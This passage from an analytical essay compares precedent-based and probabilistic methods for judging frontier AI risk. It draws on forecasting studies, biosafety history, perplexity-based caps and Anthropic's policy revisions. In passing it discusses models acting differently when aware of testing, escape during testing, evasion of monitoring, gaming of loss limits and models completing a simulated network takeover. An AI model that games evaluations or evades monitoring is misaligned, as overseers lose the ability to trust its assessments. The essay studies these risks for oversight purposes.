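A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which also selects models by size. It covers those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, wherever people use them. In the bill's findings, the legislature acknowledges that smaller companies' models may become dangerous and need further legislation, and a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. The largest change was in developers' obligations, which no longer included a ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. This suggests that the burden on developers mattered more to Newsom than the size threshold, although by then he also had advice from the expert group behind *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

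California law still imposes a duty of reasonable care after the veto. People injured by a model can sue for negligence, and a court would then have to decide what precautions the developer should have taken, probably with the developer's published framework as evidence.

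## Which method copes better with capabilities nobody has seen before?

Case-based reasoning and decision theory both struggle, for different reasons, when there is no close precedent and a mistake may hurt a great many people. People who assess frontier models are often in this situation, because a new model may do something no earlier model could. A judge, by contrast, can usually find a fairly close older case when a new kind of dispute arises, and a mistaken ruling mostly hurts the parties.

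### How each method goes wrong

If no past case is anything like the new one, Gilboa and Schmeidler's formula gives every option a score of zero, which doesn't help the decision-maker choose. In practice, people rarely admit that they have no precedent. They use the nearest case they can think of, which may resemble the new one only on the surface.

Irrelevant similarities to a past case can change what people recommend, as the psychologist Thomas Gilovich showed in 1981. He asked students of international conflict what the United States should do in an invented crisis, in which an aggressive country threatened a small democratic neighbour. Some versions contained reminders of the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars and a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. Others suggested Vietnam, with small boats and Dean Rusk Hall. Students who read the Second World War versions recommended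 a more forceful response, although they didn't rate the crisis as any more like that war.

People also overlook cases that would help them. In experiments published in 1980 and 1983, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked students how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue in the way. The answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. About 10% of students worked this out unaided. Other students had first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers down several roads at once. About 30% of them found the answer without help, and about 75% did after the experimenters hinted that the story might be useful. So more than half of the students who could use the analogy hadn't noticed it on their own, though they had read the story only minutes earlier.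 Students who had compared two such stories noticed the analogy more often, which supports the casuists' habit of using more than one paradigm.

Expected-value reasoning fails when the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. Savage was aware of this. In his example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide whether to break a sixth, which may be rotten, into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Savage called a simplified problem like this a small world, and thought it would be ridiculous to plan one's whole life the same way, with every possible policy and every possible state of the world in one table.

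Leaving an outcome out amounts to giving it a probability of zero, and no evidence about the other outcomes will raise it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about Anthropic's list of eight ways in which a misaligned model could do harm. If a company designs its defences with eight threats in mind, its success against those eight is poor evidence about a threat it didn't think of, because threats considered during design aren't a fair sample of all threats.

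In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed that people who discover a new possible outcome should keep the relative likelihoods of the old ones. Suppose a company had put 94% on its safeguards holding, 5% on limited misuse and 1% on catastrophe, and then realises that its model might also escape during testing. If the company gives escape 10%, the others fall to 84.6%, 4.5% and 0.9%. But the rule doesn't determine whether escape should get 10% or 0.1%.

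The probabilities given to outcomes on the list may also have no real basis. Bayesians often reply that the starting probability matters little because evidence will bring people's estimates together, which is true when there is plenty of evidence. Suppose one director thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous and another says 0.1%. After a test result that is ten times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, the first director should say about 53% and the second about 1%. They would need several more such results before they agreed, and with a new capability they may get only one or two before they have to vote.

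### What forecasting experiments show

*Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) tested whether people forecast conflicts better when they use analogies carefully. Experts listed past events that resembled a conflict, rated how similar each one was, and matched its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the new conflict. An administrator then derived a forecast from these answers. Across eight conflicts, 46% of these forecasts were right, compared with 32% of forecasts by experts using unaided judgement. Working with other people didn't help.

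In a companion study reported in *The Ombudsman*, Green compared 106 forecasts by unaided experts with 169 by novices, and neither group was much more accurate than guessing. The experts were right less often when they were highly confident (28% of forecasts) than when they had little confidence (41%), according to INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*.

Structured analogies worked best, at 60%, for experts who could think of at least two and had direct experience of the closest one. Some of that improvement may come from who those experts were or which conflicts they recognised. Even so, the result is bad news for anyone assessing a new AI capability, since nobody has direct experience of anything very close. The conflicts in the study were new to the forecasters but of familiar kinds, such as wars and labour disputes.

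Formal theory did no better in these experiments. In *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, Green's wider comparison of methods, game theorists were right about one time in three, much like experts without a method. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 45% of the time. The best method, at 62%, was simulated interaction, in which people act out the roles of the parties. The nearest equivalent for AI is probably to test a model in a realistic copy of the situation that causes concern. Somebody has to have thought of the danger first, but the test doesn't require a precedent or a probability.

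A much larger body of evidence favours formulas over judgement. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies in which a professional and a formula predicted the same thing about people's health or behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the professionals did so in 6% to 16%.

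Most such formulas come from past cases. A statistician takes hundreds of patients whose outcomes are known and works out how much weight each symptom deserves. The result therefore shows that people who have many recorded cases should usually combine them by a fixed rule instead of by intuition. It doesn't show that a formula is better when there are no such cases, so it doesn't favor decision theory for capabilities nobody has seen before.

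Paul Meehl, the psychologist who started this line of research, described the main exception. If a formula predicts with 90% confidence that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but the professor has just broken a leg, the formula should be ignored, because broken legs were too rare in the data to have any weight. A new AI capability is often like the broken leg. Meehl also warned that people make such exceptions far too often, and somebody who wants to release a model will readily find reasons why the formula doesn't apply.

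### Learning from cases in recombinant DNA

Genetic engineering is the best historical example of a new and possibly catastrophic technology that people learned about case by case. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. Some worried that *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, might spread a tumour virus or a toxin if given the wrong genes. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to hold off on the most worrying experiments. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed that most of the work could resume under containment.

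Nobody had a usable probability of disaster. The scientists sorted experiments by how dangerous they seemed, mostly by comparing them with known pathogens, and required stricter containment for the more worrying ones. The US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory security, from an ordinary bench to a sealed facility, required weakened strains of bacteria for riskier work, and banned some experiments.

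The guidelines then became looser as researchers gained experience. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, whatever genes people accidentally added. Researchers also tested one of the original fears by putting the DNA of a virus that causes tumours in mice into the bacteria and feeding the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. The institutes relaxed the rules substantially from 1979, and by the early 1980s most routine experiments were exempt.

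Learning from cases could work because early mistakes would probably have been small. A weakened strain that escaped from a laboratory would most likely have died, and a technician who fell ill would have been a warning to everyone else. The hazard also stayed much the same from year to year, so what people learned about *E. coli* in 1977 was still true in 1979. And one body could change the rules for most American laboratories when the evidence changed.

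The risk may have been low all along, in which case any approach that let the experiments go ahead would look wise today. A clean record could not have settled whether it was, because even if one experiment in 10,000 had been catastrophic, there would still have been a 90% chance of getting through the first 1,000 without trouble. The mouse experiment was so useful because it tried to bring about what people feared, on a scale where success would have done little harm.

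Maximin would have ruled out the experiments that showed a disaster was unlikely, as long as the disaster was conceivable. Someone maximising expected value could have supported the Asilomar approach because of what people would learn from the early experiments, but would have had to invent most of the numbers.

Some AI decisions meet the same conditions. A company that lets a few hundred customers use a model can cut off their access, and complaints will arrive within days. Publishing a model's weights does not meet the conditions. The hazard also changes with every generation of models. Tests of models are harder to interpret than tests of bacteria, which do not act differently because they are in an experiment. Mowshowitz argues that a model's awareness of being tested could considerably undermine alignment assessments.

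### A jump on a simulated network

In 2026 an AI capability appeared that earlier results did not seem to foreshadow. Folkerts and colleagues had built the simulated company network that later supplied evidence for the cybercrime estimates. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which they estimated would take a human expert about 14 hours. None of the seven models they tested, released between August 2024 and February 2026, completed all the steps. Two models from April 2026 did so in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. Anterola and colleagues call this test the best public proxy for the kind of ability that companies' cyber thresholds describe.

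A forecaster who treated each earlier model as a case, and asked only whether it had completed the network, would have seen seven failures in a row. The most recent of these models was also the most similar to the next one, so the natural forecast was another failure.

A more careful forecaster would have counted steps. With a fixed computing budget, the average number of steps rose from 1.7 for the August 2024 model to 9.8 for the February 2026 one. The average would reach 32 in 2030 if it kept rising in a straight line, or in early 2027 if it kept growing by the same percentage each month, and both forecasts are too late.

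Someone with a model of the task might have reasoned differently. If every step is equally hard and one failure ends the attempt, an average of 9.8 steps implies about a 91% chance of success at each step and about a 5% chance of completing all 32. Halving the failure rate at each step would raise the chance of completing the network to about 24%, and cutting the rate to a fifth of its original level would raise the chance to about 57%. So a fairly ordinary gain in reliability can take a model from almost never finishing to finishing often.

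The equal-steps assumption is crude. Folkerts and colleagues found that ten times the computing budget improved results by up to 59%, which would bring the average to about 16 steps and the implied chance of finishing to about 20%. Even so, no February model finished, and the best run stopped after 22 steps, probably because the later steps are harder. A forecaster who used this assumption would have expected success slightly too early, while one who extrapolated the averages would have expected it much too late. A company deciding when to have safeguards ready is better off expecting success slightly too early.

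This is hindsight, and a different model of the task could have given a worse answer. If the forecaster had believed that one late step was impossible for AI, the calculation would have given a prediction of zero. Case-based reasoning could also have done better with a broader class of precedents, such as other difficult tests on which AI models went from near-zero to high scores within about a year. But someone would first have had to judge that progress on a school mathematics exam was a relevant precedent for a simulated network.

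### How well people have forecast AI

Recorded forecasts are better evidence than reconstructions like this. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict how well AI would do on two tests by June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best model at the time scored about 7%. Their median forecast was 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, they forecast 57.1% and the result was 67.5%.

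In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts in subjects such as AI and biosecurity and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting ordinary political and economic events. The participants made forecasts alone and then in teams, and tried to persuade one another.

In 2025 the institute checked the forecasts that had come due. Averaged over four questions about AI progress, the superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to what happened, and the experts 24.6%. For example, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had considered 2.3% likely by that year and the experts 8.6%. The four questions are closely related, so this is more like one large surprise than four separate ones, but both groups underestimated progress.

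Superforecasters are known for starting from base rates, a numerical form of case-based reasoning, while experts presumably rely more on their ideas about how AI works. The experts did better, which is some evidence for reasoning from a model of the process when a field is speeding up. The evidence is fairly weak because both groups used both kinds of reasoning and both were badly wrong.

The tournament provides even less evidence about who is right on the largest risks. The median expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The institute found no relationship between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of such risks. People who predict test scores well may not predict catastrophes well, and nobody can check the catastrophe forecasts in time to use them.

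A later study by the institute shows a better way to use such estimates. In 2025 it asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, along with 22 strong forecasters, about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of leading virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025. The conditional estimate was still useful even though the date forecast was wrong, because anyone who believed it could replace 0.3% with 1.5% as soon as the test results came in.

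Both methods work less well when tests can't tell models apart. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that many benchmarks are now obsolete. If two models score 98%, the test can't show whether the second is slightly better or far more capable. A case-based reasoner then has one less way to judge how similar the models are, and a risk model has one less input.

The choice of test also affects whether progress seems to be speeding up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes an acceleration around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But there was no acceleration on an index built from a fourth test, where models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. This may be because recent training has not concentrated on tasks of that kind.

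### One measure for every model?

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist offered a measure that does not depend on any particular task. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. Developers give it text that it did not see in training and check how much probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next. The log-perplexity, also called the loss, is

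L = −(1/n) Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens)

where n is the number of tokens. A lower figure means better predictions. OpenAI measures it on its own source code, as Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, explains. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. If the logarithms are natural ones, the typical probability given to the right token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to about 47% for that model.

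Pachocki wants common limits that companies would not cross until their monitoring caught up. These limits are if-then commitments with a trigger that still works when a model gains abilities nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's leaders took up the idea a week later. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to agree on limits for superintelligence, with safeguards in place before each step up.

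Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it does not register what a model gains afterwards from reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches it to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of the comparisons, which set loss beside an index of capability:

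| Model | Loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher on the index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their index scores rose from 130 to 140.

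How much we can learn from loss also depends on the period. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training. Cotra and Denain (2026) estimate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Somebody who had fitted a line to the first three years would have confidently predicted too slow a fall. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

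A loss figure also doesn't indicate which abilities to expect. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's expectation about 0.70 seems to rest on what happened at earlier values, so it is an argument from past cases, even though it uses a number.

Kaplan also thinks developers could game a limit, since the way they train a model or format the evaluation can change its loss. Because the limit applies to low losses, they would try to make the model look worse than it is. Even if nobody games the limit, losses are hard to compare between companies. If one company's system cuts text into longer tokens, each token is harder to guess, and an equally good model will have a higher loss per token. Since every company measures loss on its own code, Kaplan compares only how steeply the losses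 fall.

The most serious objection may be that companies could keep improving their models in other ways once they reached the cap. They could put more work into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks might be the more dangerous route, or look for better training methods, as Lorica notes. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue. Among reasoning models with published weights, capability at a given perplexity rose about half as fast as the best such models improved overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. On this estimate, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies' models, especially if a cap left those companies no other way to improve them.

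Anyone can calculate perplexity for a new model, but a given value doesn't mean the same thing as it did for older models. Perplexity is probably more useful as a warning than as a limit. If loss falls suddenly, a company can learn right after pretraining, before it knows what the model can do, that its old cases and risk estimates may no longer apply.

Kaplan would rather use several measures, covering general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's internal Model 2 is an example of why one index isn't enough. Mowshowitz reports that it was only 1.5 points ahead on the company's capability index, about a month of ordinary progress. But on a test of whether it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. A company that watched only the index would have treated Model 2 as a routine update.

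## Which method is easier to bend towards the answer one wants?

For Model 2, one of Anthropic's measures pointed to a month of ordinary progress and another pointed to a large jump. Motivated reasoning will tend to make the first measure more convincing to someone who hopes a model is routine, perhaps without their noticing why.

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, is the standard account of how people reason towards the answer they want. Kunda argued that people can't simply believe whatever they like, because they want to see themselves as objective. They try to build a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and they reach the conclusion they want only if they can find enough support for it. Their wishes affect which facts they recall, which rules they apply and how hard they look for flaws. In one of Kunda's experiments, people read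 an article linking caffeine to a disease in women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but among men, caffeine consumption made no difference.

If Kunda is right, a method is hard to bend when it leaves few ways to build a respectable justification. Christopher Hsee studied this in *Elastic Justification* (1995), using choices in which one factor should have decided the matter and another was tempting but irrelevant. The tempting factor was more likely to sway people when the proper one was vague, or "elastic" in Hsee's term, because they could then interpret the proper factor to support the option they wanted.

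Both methods leave room to favor the answer one wants. Case-based reasoning depends on which precedents one chooses and which differences one counts, while a calculation depends on the probabilities, the baseline and the list of outcomes. In the release example, a director who wants full release can justify it without lying or citing a new fact. In the calculation, lowering the chance of catastrophe from 0.5% to 0.3% is enough. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's case-based formula, the director could lower the similarity of one bad release from 0.3 to 0.1.

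### Casuists and judges

In the *Provincial Letters* (1656–57), Pascal accused Jesuit casuists of finding an authority for whatever a penitent wished to do. One of his main targets was probabilism, the doctrine that you may act on an opinion with respectable support even if the opposite opinion has better support. A single serious theologian could be enough support, and many had published. For example, the Church forbade duels, but Pascal quotes a casuist who lets a man walk to the field agreed for the duel and defend himself if attacked there.

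Pascal chose the worst examples he could find because he was defending his friend Antoine Arnauld in a bitter quarrel with the Jesuits. But Pope Innocent XI condemned 65 lax propositions in 1679, so the Jesuits' enemies weren't the only people who saw a problem. Jonsen and Toulmin accept that the abuse was real, but they blame the lax casuists instead of the method. An AI company could abuse case-based reasoning in a similar way by searching a dozen rivals' releases for the one with the weakest safeguards and calling it the precedent.

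Braman and Nelson (2007), in *Mechanism of Motivated Reasoning?*, tested whether people's wishes affect how similar two cases look to them. Undergraduates and law students read a mock newspaper article about a discrimination dispute and an earlier case that one side cited as a precedent. The researchers varied the earlier case's outcome and how closely its facts matched the dispute. Participants tended to see more similarity when the precedent helped the side they favoured. This happened mostly when the precedent was moderately similar, because very close and very remote precedents left less room for interpretation. Precedents in frontier AI are often moderately similar, since the usual comparison is with an earlier model that had similar training but less ability.

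In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave just over 30 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war crimes case, with realistic briefs and documents. They randomly varied whether the precedent helped the defendant and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant. The defendant's character strongly affected the decisions, and the precedent had no detectable effect. In their written reasons, the judges discussed law and policy but not the defendant's character.

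A sample that small could miss a moderate effect of precedent. In *Judges in the Lab* (2021), Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues repeated the exercise with 299 judges from seven countries. They could barely detect an effect of precedent, and estimated it to be smaller than the effect of the defendant's irrelevant traits. Precedent may matter more in the judges' ordinary work, because in the experiment they were applying the law of an unfamiliar court, with no colleagues to persuade and no higher court to overrule them.

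Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) found less political bias in judges than in the public in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*. They asked 253 sitting judges and 800 members of the public to interpret ambiguous laws. In one problem, participants had to decide whether leaving water containers in the desert was littering. Some read that the water was for migrants crossing the border illegally, and others that it was for workers building a border fence. The public's answers followed their politics, but the judges' answers didn't, even though the judges were politically divided on subjects such as climate change. Practising lawyers also resisted this bias, but law students were only slightly less biased than the public, so professional experience or selection seems to matter more than knowing how legal reasoning works.

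This study concerned the wording of laws, not precedents. It shows that judges can put their politics aside, but not that past cases help them do it. The two sets of results are compatible, because judges know they shouldn't vote according to their politics but may be less alert to sympathy for a particular defendant. Reviewers at an AI company have no comparable professional training in deciding from cases, and the answer affects their own employer.

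### Estimates by people with a stake

Numbers don't protect people from this either. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Kahan, Peters and colleagues gave 1,111 Americans invented results from a trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Didn't use it | 107 | 21 |

About 75% of the people who used the cream improved, compared with 84% of those who didn't, though the cream seems to work if one looks only at the largest number. Participants who were good with numbers were more likely to get this right. Others saw the same figures labelled as the effect of handgun bans on crime, and did better when the correct answer suited their politics. The gap was about 25 percentage points among less numerate people and 45 among highly numerate ones. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people use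 their skill selectively, working through the figures when the obvious answer is unwelcome.

The difference between the two groups has not held up well. A preregistered replication by Persson and colleagues (2021) didn't support it, and Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US sample. It is safer to conclude that skill with numbers offers little protection than that it makes the bias worse.

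Unlike most risk estimates, the skin cream problem has a correct answer that anybody can check. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of participants a harder task. They read the file of a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist claimed $100,000, and guessed what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy. When participants learned their roles before reading the file, those playing the motorcyclist guessed about $18,500 more than those playing the other driver. When they learned their roles after reading it, the gap was about $7,000. Their stakes lasted for one session, whereas an AI company's staff may have years of salary and shares at stake.

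*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) comes closest to comparing two methods under the same pressure. The researchers paid 108 psychologists and psychiatrists to assess how dangerous some offenders were. All received the same files, but some believed the prosecution had hired them and others believed the defence had. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The gap was larger on a checklist that requires judgements about personality, such as whether the offender feels remorse, than on one that mostly counts recorded facts, such as age and previous convictions.

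The second checklist left less room for bias, but it drew on a long record of offenders whose later behaviour was known. AI companies can count how often a filter fails in testing, but not how often people try to start a pandemic. The result therefore supports formulas with countable inputs, but is weak evidence about formulas whose inputs are guesses.

Large public works show what can happen when the estimators want a project to go ahead. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) examined 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels. Almost nine in ten cost more than planners had estimated, the average overrun was 28%, and estimates had not improved in 70 years. Honest estimates should be too high as well as too low, and the errors should shrink with experience, so Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that planners were deliberately misleading the public.

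Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) pointed out in *Cost Overruns and Demand Shortfalls* that unbiased estimates could produce the same pattern. If governments tend to build the projects that look cheapest, they will mostly pick ones with underestimated costs, which is the optimizer's curse again. Biased estimates and this selection effect probably both contribute. Builders eventually learn what a bridge costs, but a company that underestimates a small chance of catastrophe will usually never discover its mistake.

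Banks are a closer parallel, because regulators allowed large banks to use their own models of how likely borrowers were to default, and a bank whose model showed more risk had to hold more capital. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared German banks' estimates with what happened to the loans. The banks systematically understated the risk, and those that gained most from doing so understated it most. An AI company that has to pause when its own estimate crosses a limit has the same incentive to understate risk, but nobody will have thousands of outcomes to check its estimates against.

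### Once in 33 billion years

In 2011 two research teams, one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters of this work, called gain-of-function research, said it would help the world prepare for a pandemic. Critics feared that a modified virus would escape and cause one. The US government paused funding for some of these experiments in October 2014, and both sides published calculations of the risk.

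In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk of a pandemic starting from a laboratory infection. They took the infection rate from American high-containment laboratories, where four staff infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years came to 0.2% a year for each laboratory. Using earlier modelling, they put the chance that one infected worker would start a global outbreak at between 5% and 60%. Multiplying the two gave each laboratory a chance of about 0.01% to 0.1% a year of starting a pandemic. They put the expected deaths at 2,000 to 1.4 million per laboratory-year.

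Fouchier (2015) replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He based his calculation on his own laboratory, which had extra containment, vaccinated staff and plans to isolate anyone who became infected. He estimated less than one pandemic in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply roughly one pandemic per laboratory every 1,000 to 10,000 years, so the two estimates differ by a factor of 3 million to 33 million.

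Much of this disagreement is about precedents. Lipsitch and Inglesby treated Fouchier's laboratory as similar to ones where staff had caught infections other than influenza. Fouchier argued that his laboratory was different. Each extra safeguard then counted as reducing the risk, but the total reduction depends on how the safeguards fail. Five safeguards that each fail one time in ten all fail together one time in 100,000 if their failures are independent, but about one time in 100 if there is a 1% chance that bad management disables them all.

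An estimate as low as Fouchier's also has to allow for mistakes in the calculation. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg argue that when an argument yields a tiny probability, the chance that the argument is wrong can matter far more than the probability itself. If there is one chance in 1,000 that Fouchier made a serious error, and the true yearly risk would then be 0.01%, that adds a risk of one in 10 million a year, more than 3,000 times his figure.

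Fouchier's research depended on the answer, and Lipsitch had opposed such experiments before he published this calculation. That doesn't prove either reasoned backwards from a conclusion, because someone who honestly expects a low risk will want the research to continue. But if careful scientists can differ by a factor of millions, a company's staff could easily find a defensible figure on whichever side of a limit they prefer.

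On this evidence, neither method is clearly harder to bend. How far each can be bent seems to depend more on how many of the inputs other people can count or check. A written calculation has the advantage of showing readers where the two sides disagree. Anyone can compare Fouchier's infection rate with Lipsitch and Inglesby's, but nobody could have learned from the judges' written reasons that a defendant's character had affected the outcome. Case-based reasoning has a modest advantage too, because a very close precedent leaves little room for argument, while nothing constrains a probability that nobody can check. A US government-commissioned analysis by Gryphon Scientific (2016) avoided relying on absolute probabilities by mostly comparing the modified viruses with natural ones.

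### Pressure inside Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky, the critic of rough expected-value estimates, joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 to work on its safety framework. He led the drafting of version 3.0, which dropped the promise to pause. When Anthropic published it in February 2026, he wrote that the old policy had put distorting pressure on the company's risk assessments. If Anthropic had declared that a model had passed one of the upper thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down alone, a great sacrifice that he thought would bring the public little benefit. He described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked the relevant capabilities and that its safeguards would be strong enough in time.

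Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, and he gives no example of an assessment that the pressure changed. He had also been arguing for the new policy for about a year, partly because of this pressure. His account is good evidence that staff felt pressure, since admitting it is unflattering to the company, but weak evidence that the pressure affected the results.

Karnofsky argues more broadly that strict commitments work when the target is ambitious but achievable. He credits the old policy with Anthropic's filters against biological and chemical misuse, which needed help from many teams with other priorities. The policy's upper thresholds would have required protection against state-backed hackers, and he saw no way to achieve that within two years without something close to a pause. He thinks people respond to an unreasonable rule by complying with its wording while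 ignoring its purpose. He expects Risk Reports to be more honest because an unwelcome conclusion no longer triggers an excessive penalty.

Critics reply that flexible rules make it easier to rationalise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. Habryka agrees that the old policy was "obviously unworkable" and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wants the company held accountable for breaking a promise. He recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Ulysses.

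In August, Mowshowitz argued that companies should honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count, because people rushing to release a model will always find reasons why it shouldn't. He would let a company loosen its rules on good evidence, but would demand much better evidence when a decision is pending. He expects companies to get round thresholds when a crossing looks harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed one even if it hasn't. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos, which no written trigger required, fits the second expectation.

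Both sides expect some bending but disagree about where it does more harm. When a rule is costly, staff are tempted to adjust the assessment. Without the rule, they can report the risk honestly and then find a reason to go ahead. The evidence from German banks supports Karnofsky's claim that costly rules distort estimates, although few people would conclude that banks should have no capital requirements. His solution seems preferable if outsiders can check the assessment and respond to it, since a distorted assessment misleads regulators as well as the company. An honest assessment changes little if outsiders can neither check it nor respond to it.

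Later events support each side. The Next Web reported that in August Anthropic also decided its February report should have rated the risk from its models "low" instead of "very low", because it had overlooked the platforms where contractors give models human feedback. This correction was unflattering, but it may have been easier to publish because no pause depended on it. Mowshowitz wrote in April that he would admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost. The November delay counts somewhat against his prediction, though people can disagree about whether six weeks is an extended period.

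### Rewording a threshold

Changing a standard shortly before having to meet it is one sign of motivated reasoning. Anthropic's change log for its policy contains an example. The ASL-3 security standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote so that the standard no longer covered any sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 and activated the ASL-3 safeguards.

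The timing looks bad, but Anthropic may simply have been stating what most of its staff already understood. Karnofsky writes that staff had disagreed about what the standard covered, and that protecting the weights even from technical employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic also published the change, which made the timing easy to notice.

The threshold for automated AI research has changed more often:

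| When | What would cross the threshold |
| --- | --- |
| March 2025 | One threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research, and a higher one for dramatically faster progress |
| February 2026 | AI squeezes two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | The same, but clearly meaning progress in overall capabilities, not researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI |

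Anthropic described the April change as a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy. But a calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows that the two readings differ widely. Capabilities improve through more computing power and better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of the work, so researchers have to do four to nine times as much. On these assumptions, a threshold at doubled productivity would be reached much earlier than one at doubled progress.

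Anthropic chose the reading of "two years of progress" under which the threshold takes longer to reach, but that is also the more natural reading. The word "expect" in the July version lets Anthropic declare the threshold crossed earlier, before any model has shown the full speed-up. If Anthropic was bending the wording to avoid the threshold, it did so inconsistently.

### Sixteen colleagues and a factor of two

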